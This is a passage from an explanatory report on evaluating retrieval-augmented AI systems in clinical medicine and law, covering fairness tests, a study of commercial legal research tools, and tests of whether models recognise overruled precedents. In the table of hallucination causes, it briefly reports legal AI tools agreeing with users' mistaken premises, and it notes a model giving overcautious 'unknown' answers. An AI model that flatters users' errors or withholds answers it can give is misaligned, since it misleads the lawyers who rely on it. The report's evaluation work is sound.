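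The gains were largest for the weakest models. DeepSeek R1 rose only from 86.9% to 88.1%, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from 24.9% to 57.5%. Llama's gain is partly an artefact, because without documents the model tended to choose option A whatever the question, and retrieval corrected this. In *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, a study of a German guideline on oral surgery, an automatic judge also found clear gains for the weaker models and small or non-significant ones for the strong ones.

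A developer who tests a clinical assistant only on questions written from its own guidelines will overestimate how much retrieval helps, because doctors will also ask questions that the guidelines do not cover. Lewis, Thio and colleagues told their models to reply to such questions that they had found no relevant guideline, but did not test thoroughly whether the models did so.

### Changing only the patient's race or gender

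In *Bias Evaluation and Mitigation in Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question-Answering Systems*, Ji, Zhang and Wang took exam questions, added a word for the patient's race (Caucasian, African American, Asian or Hispanic) or gender (male, female or non-binary), and compared the documents retrieved for each version.

Their overlap score is the number of documents that the versions share, divided by the number that at least one version retrieved. If two lists of 15 have 12 documents in common, the overlap is 12/18, or 67%. Across four models and four sets of questions, the score ranged from 61.1% to 75.5% with ordinary prompts, so changing one word about the patient replaced a substantial part of the retrieved documents.

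Like the toxic-comment test by Oliveira and colleagues, this result does not show that any group received worse evidence, and the researchers reported no comparison with a neutral word. The overlap also varied with the language model. On one set of exam questions, it was 70.4% for DeepSeek-R1 8B and 74.0% for Llama 3 8B, which is odd because the search normally runs before the model reads anything.

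Ji and colleagues used majority voting to reduce the differences between groups. The system answers several versions of each question, each with a different race or gender, and gives the most common answer. They report the largest difference in accuracy between any two groups, overall and among questions that the model could have answered. The figures below are for DeepSeek-R1 8B on one set of multiple-choice questions.

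| Method | Accuracy | Largest gap, all questions | Largest gap, answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 18.7% | 13 points | 11 points |
| Majority vote | 22.9% | 7 points | 6 points |

Both accuracies are below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. In nine of the study's 12 combinations of model and multiple-choice set, accuracy with an ordinary prompt was below 25%, and Llama 3 8B got only 11.2% on one set. Scores that low suggest a fault in the test, perhaps that the scoring program could not read the format of many answers. For comparison, the similar Llama 3.1 8B answered 49.4% of the exam questions correctly without documents in the study by Kim, Sohn and colleagues.

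Fairness figures based on answers this poor are weak evidence. A gap between groups could reflect how often the program could read the answers, and a smaller gap does not mean better care. The remaining 7 points are also hard to interpret, because the groups would necessarily have equal accuracy if every version of a question received the winning answer. Voting would also give a man and a woman the same answer even when the right treatment depends on sex.

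### Random variation in retrieval

Another proposal is to randomly vary which records the search returns, so that patients from smaller groups appear more often. *Stochastic Retrieval for Fairness–Accuracy Trade-offs in Clinical RAG* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 4,485 hospital discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a public collection of intensive-care records. For each patient, BM25 found similar past patients and the system listed the main procedure each had undergone. Llama 3.1 8B then had to choose which of four procedures the current patient had undergone.

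Accuracy was 80% without the similar patients, 92% with the five closest and about 90% with more. From the start, accuracy for the largest group was within about one point of accuracy for everyone else, whether patients were grouped by ethnicity, gender, religion or type of insurance.

The researchers measured imbalance in whose records the search returned. Their measure is 0 when each group's share of the retrieved records equals its share of the collection, and it rises towards 1 as the two shares diverge. Gender was the least balanced of the four attributes. For the randomised searches, the table lists accuracy for men first, then for women.

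| Records retrieved | Search | Accuracy | Gender imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ordinary | 92% overall | 0.324 |
| 5 | Mildly random | 87%, 89% | 0.199 |
| 5 | Highly random | 78%, 80% | 0.175 |
| 100 | Ordinary | about 90% overall | 0.221 |
| 100 | Mildly random | 88%, 88% | 0.070 |
| 100 | Highly random | 73%, 73% | 0.040 |

Mild randomness removed much of the imbalance but lowered accuracy by roughly 2 to 4 points. Strong randomness eliminated the benefit of retrieval, and with 100 records, accuracy for both men and women was about 7 points lower than with no records.

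Lunardi and colleagues recommend the milder setting with more than five records as the best compromise. But there was almost no accuracy gap between groups to begin with, so it is unclear what patients gain from the more balanced records. Balancing the records might matter more in a task where one group gets worse answers.

There may also be a larger gap behind the tiny ones, because the researchers merged all the smaller ethnic groups into one. Asian patients made up 3% of the collection, or about 135 of those tested. With accuracy near 90%, the margin of error for a group that size is about 5 percentage points either way, so reporting Asian patients separately would not have reliably revealed a moderate gap.

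### Current sources and repeated tests

Kim, Sohn and colleagues note that, under regulators' guidance on clinical decision support software, clinicians should be able to review the basis for certain recommendations themselves. A RAG system seems well suited to this because it can cite its sources, but the citations help only if they support the advice. Even after the improvements, 36.3% of the passages the system cited for the *JAMA* cases were irrelevant.

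*Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of AI in liver medicine, lists what developers should evaluate before such a system supports live decisions: source coverage, search accuracy, citation faithfulness, version control, and performance after guidelines change. The last two concern outdated advice. The NICE system, for instance, used guidelines downloaded on 16 July 2025, so the clinicians' ratings apply only to those editions.

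Evaluators can use guideline updates to test retrieval. Bergamaschi and colleagues compared the US edition of BMJ Best Practice from December 2025 with that of September 2026 and had a model write 630 cases about advice that had changed. Web search raised the Gemini models' adherence to the new advice by 4.6 points, compared with 0.8 points on the general cases. Repeating this test after each update would show whether a system had picked up the changes, and would test retrieval on knowledge that even a strong model lacks.

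Kim, Sohn and colleagues recommend retesting a system with and without retrieval whenever the language model, retriever, corpus or intended use changes. In their tests, the same search improved Llama 3.1 8B's results on the benchmark questions but worsened those of the stronger GPT-5.4.

Tests of demographic subgroups need questions that could reveal a difference. In the HIV study, nearly every model got a perfect score for absence of demographic bias, but Cardenal-Antolin and colleagues point out that their questions were not designed to provoke bias. The judge also flagged bias wrongly, for example by taking points off Gemini 2.5 Pro for a clinically appropriate mention of a patient's African descent in a kidney diagnosis.

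Good answers must also change what clinicians do. In the study by Bergamaschi and colleagues, nine primary-care physicians worked through 200 cases. The share of their plans that followed the guidance rose from 50.5% to 70.0% when they could see AI recommendations, mainly because they left out less. *First, do NOHARM* reports a randomised study of 101 US physicians, who also did better with AI assistance than with conventional resources. Yet they often left out valuable recommendations the AI had given them, and they still scored lower than many of the AI systems alone.

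## Assessing retrieval in law

An answer can quote a relevant legal passage accurately and still be wrong if the passage has no legal force in the place or at the time the question concerns. Lawyers call a source that a court must follow *binding authority*. The wording of a passage is often not enough to tell whether it is binding.

### Why similar text can lack authority

Suppose a landlord disputes the 60-day notice period in court, and the housing adviser's corpus contains a dozen judgments about notice. Judges reuse one another's phrases, so the judgments may read almost alike. To find the one that governs the case, the adviser has to check four things:

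- *Jurisdiction:* a ruling from a neighbouring state does not bind the local court, even if the two states' laws have the same wording.
- *Court level:* a higher court's ruling prevails over a lower court's, and a full appeals court can overturn a panel of its own judges.
- *Amendment and repeal:* a judgment that correctly applied the 30-day rule is little help once the legislature has replaced that rule.
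- *Later decisions:* a court can overrule an earlier judgment, or limit it to cases with particular facts.

A judgment that overrules an earlier one usually summarises it first, and similarity search may retrieve that summary because it closely matches a question about the old rule. If the system splits the judgment into chunks, the model may receive the summary without the paragraph that rejects it. Judgments also set out the losing side's arguments in the same vocabulary as the court's own reasoning, so the search may return those arguments instead.

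Deciding what to search for sometimes requires legal analysis. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that was asked whether a court should dismiss a lawsuit over a fatal plane crash. It retrieved material on motions to dismiss in bankruptcy and patent cases, but the answer depended on negligence law.

### A test of commercial research tools

The plane-crash question was part of a test of three RAG products sold to US lawyers. Lexis+ AI, from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research, from Thomson Reuters, search large collections of cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI, also from Thomson Reuters, searches only practice guides written by the company's lawyers. LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free" citations, and Thomson Reuters had said its method avoided hallucinations.

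The test had 202 questions. Forty came word for word from a legal benchmark and a bar exam course, and the researchers wrote or adapted the rest. There were 80 general research questions, 70 whose answers depended on the jurisdiction or on a change in the law, and 30 about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion. The other 22 contained a false premise. One was a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight meant for solar panels.

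The researchers registered the study and its questions on 22 March 2024, before running the questions, so they could not pick them after seeing which ones the products got wrong. They had already tried one question, about abortion law, and they reworded a few later, but leaving out the reworded ones made little difference to the results.

They graded the answers by hand, using these definitions:

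- *Accurate:* the answer is correct and cites valid legal sources for its key claims.
- *Incomplete:* the product declines to answer, or gives a correct answer without citing sources for its key claims.
- *Misgrounded:* the answer is correct, but a cited source does not support it or does not apply, for example because it comes from the wrong jurisdiction.
- *Hallucinated:* the answer contains a false statement or is misgrounded.

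An answer that faithfully repeats an overruled case would get full marks on an ordinary support score, but here it counts as a hallucination. Another grader re-marked 48 of the answers, and the two grades matched 85.4% of the time.

The table shows the results in percent. The last column leaves out the incomplete answers.

| Product | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, among complete answers |
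|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | 17 | 46 |

GPT-4, which answered the same questions without documents, hallucinated more often than any of the three products. But it answered more questions than the two Thomson Reuters products, and when those products answered, they were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4.

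Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, so comparing the two comes close to comparing one model with and without retrieval. But the comparison may overstate the benefit of retrieval, because the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which probably led it to guess more.

### Overruled and inapplicable sources

The products list the documents they retrieve, so the researchers could compare these with each hallucinated answer and look for likely causes, sometimes finding more than one.

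| Cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor retrieval | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| Inapplicable authority | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| Reasoning error | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| Agreeing with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Multiplying these shares by the hallucination rates shows that inapplicable authority affected about 6% to 8% of all questions for each product. Westlaw's higher overall hallucination rate came mostly from reasoning errors, in which the model misread documents that were often relevant.

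Several answers relied on law that a court had already rejected:

- Practical Law's answer on abortion restrictions gave the "undue burden" test, which the US Supreme Court abandoned in 2022. All three guides it cited discussed the change, and one mentioned it in its title.
- Lexis+ AI's answer on searching a driver's car presented a California ruling, *Arturo D.*, as good law. In support, it cited *People v. Lopez*, the decision that overruled it.
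- Another Lexis+ AI answer described a Missouri ban on camping on state land as if it were in force, and cited the judgment that struck it down.
- A Westlaw answer gave a ruling by a panel of a federal appeals court, although the full court had overruled the panel.

Legal publishers already track how later courts have treated each case, LexisNexis through Shepard's and Westlaw through KeyCite. These records resemble the replacement records that some memory systems keep, but they don't prevent every error. A symbol attached to a whole judgment doesn't show whether each passage in it still states the law. In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which was still valid and had a positive Shepard's symbol. The answer was wrong because it relied on that judgment's description of *Casey*, an overruled case.

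Westlaw's answers sometimes repeated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out any that KeyCite has flagged. If so, the safeguard removes the reader's best clue that the rule is no longer valid.

The correct answers in a legal test can also become outdated. On one question, Practical Law answered that people under domestic-violence restraining orders can be barred from buying guns in the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals region that includes Texas. The graders marked this wrong because that region's court had ruled that the federal ban on such people possessing guns was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in June 2024, after the test, so the answer would now probably count as right.

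### The companies' objections

The first version of the study, in May 2024, tested Practical Law but not Westlaw's tool. Thomson Reuters objected that Practical Law was not meant for researching cases and statutes. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, replied in LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) that the company had turned down three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. Thomson Reuters then granted access, and the retest produced the 33% figure.

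Mike Dahn, who runs Westlaw product management, responded for Thomson Reuters that its internal tests had found about 90% accuracy on the questions customers typically ask. Two lawyers graded each answer, and a more senior one settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had included types of questions the company rarely or never sees.

Magesh and colleagues accept that their questions are not representative. They chose difficult ones to test the companies' claims, and they point out that only the companies know what lawyers ask. Both figures could be right, each for its own set of questions. But the companies had published no benchmark results, so outsiders could not check the 90% figure.

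LexisNexis objected to the definition of a hallucination. Its chief product officer, Jeff Pfeifer, told LawNext that the company's own analysis had found a much lower rate. He said the company's promise concerned linked citations, which let users check the source. Magesh and colleagues counter that a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in answer to every question and still keep such a promise.

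*How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?*, a later post by Dahn (2024), proposed the word "errors" because many people take "hallucination" to mean an invention. This is a fair point, since many of the answers counted in Westlaw's 33% hallucination rate misread real cases. But misread cases are harder to catch than invented ones, because a search for an invented case finds nothing, while a lawyer has to read a real case to discover that it does not support the answer.

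The definition also penalises long answers, since one false statement is enough. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis+ AI's 219. If errors were spread evenly over the words, Lexis+ AI's rate of 21% would rise to about 31% at Westlaw's length. Length would then explain a little under half of the gap between Lexis+ AI's rate and Westlaw's 44%.

### Newer versions

These rates describe products from spring 2024. LexisNexis released a new version of its tool in late April, just after the researchers tested the old one, and Pfeifer said the new version addressed many of the problems. For this reason, beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) advises caution in using the results.

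The same article also reports that in April 2026, in *U.S. v. Farris*, a federal appeals court found errors in a brief prepared with CoCounsel, a Westlaw AI tool that the lawyer had apparently used after August 2025. One brief is not enough to tell how often such errors occur or how much the tool was at fault.

Researchers could retest the current versions because Magesh and colleagues kept a random half of their questions unpublished, so that developers could not train models on them. Tests of systems that researchers built themselves, such as the date filter for German statutes, show what careful retrieval can achieve but not how well commercial products work.

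### Whether models recognise an overruling

Even when the search finds the judgment that overruled a case, the model has to recognise that the case was overruled. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. The test involved no search, because the models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words.

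There were three tasks:

1. Name every case that this decision overruled.
2. Did the later decision overrule the earlier one? The options were true, false and unknown, and the right answer was always "true".
3. Did the earlier decision overrule the later one? The right answer was always "false", since a court cannot overrule a decision that does not exist yet.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

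| Model | Name the overruled case | Confirm the overruling | Reject the reversed claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 71.2 | 75.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3 | 42.4 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 33.5 | 6.4 | 62.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.8 | 11.9 | 91.9 |
| Qwen3 235B | 2.1 | 1.3 | 97.5 |

The two best models failed the first task for more than a quarter of the decisions. This count includes some partial failures, because a model that named only one of two overruled cases got no credit. On the second task, Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times, while GPT-5 wrongly answered "false" 55 times. For a lawyer, a wrong "false" is worse than an "unknown", because it implies that the old case is still good law.

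GPT-5 did worse on older decisions. It named the overruled cases for 82% of decisions since 1954, 54% of those from 1882 to 1953, and 35% of earlier ones, although the earliest group had only 17 pairs. Zhang and colleagues attribute the decline to archaic language and to training data that consists mostly of modern legal text.

The lowest scores may partly reflect the test's format. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right case for 79 decisions but confirmed the overruling for only 15, though confirming should be easier. The "unknown" option seems to have made it overly cautious. The test also had no pairs in which a decision discussed an earlier case without overruling it, so it did not measure how often a model would wrongly report that a valid case had been overruled, a mistake a research tool also has to avoid.

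### When the meaning changes but the text does not

A system that stores the start and end date of every version of a law can still give the wrong answer, because courts can change what a law means without changing its wording. De Martim (2026) argues this in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity*, using the presumption of innocence clause in Brazil's constitution as an example. The clause has had the same text since 1988, but Brazil's courts have repeatedly changed their view of whether a person can be imprisoned after an appeals court upholds the conviction and before all further appeals are over.

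| Period | Imprisonment before the final judgment | Decision that began the period |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2009 | Allowed | HC 68.726 |
| 2009–2016 | Not allowed | HC 84.078 |
| 2016–2019 | Allowed | HC 126.292 |
| From 2019 | Not allowed | ADCs 43, 44 and 54 |

A date filter would return the same clause for all four periods. De Martim proposes recording each binding decision as a dated event linked to the clause it interprets, so that the system could return the text along with the interpretation in force on the date in question. If the system had no record of the decisions, it should warn that the text alone might not settle the matter. When a new law displaces an old one without naming it, he recommends that the system refer the question to a lawyer unless an official source has recognised the repeal.

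A case may call for an interpretation of a statute that is newer than the events. US courts usually apply a new reading of a statute to pending cases, even if the events happened earlier. A question about events in 2018 might therefore need the 2018 text of a statute and this year's interpretation of it, and a single date filter would miss one of them.

De Martim works for Brazil's Federal Senate and writes mainly about legislation. *Deterministic Legal Agents* (de Martim, 2025) specifies a system in which a language model interprets the question and ordinary software looks up the version and its history. Neither paper includes an experiment, so neither measures how much the approach would improve answers. The approach would also depend on someone recording every relevant decision, a much bigger job than recording amendments.

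### Who has to check the documents

Under US rules, lawyers are responsible for checking AI output. Most states have adopted versions of the American Bar Association's model rules, which require lawyers to be competent and to supervise work done by others. Bar associations in California, New York and Florida have published guidance on applying these duties to AI. By May 2024, more than 25 federal judges had ordered lawyers to disclose or limit their use of AI in court.

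These duties are hard to meet when the products' error rates are unknown. Lawyers can check every citation by hand, which uses up much of the time the tool saves, or trust the tool without knowing its risks. According to Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial*, the law firm Paul Weiss tested one product for nearly a year and a half without developing hard metrics, because checking its output took so much work.

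The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations that hold personal data to keep it accurate and, where necessary, up to date, and to take reasonable steps to correct or erase inaccurate data promptly. For a housing service in the EU, this would cover a tenant's file that still lists a debt she has paid. If the service corrected the file but left the old chunks in the search index, the assistant could go on telling staff that she owed money. The rule would not cover the old 30-day page, which contains no personal data.
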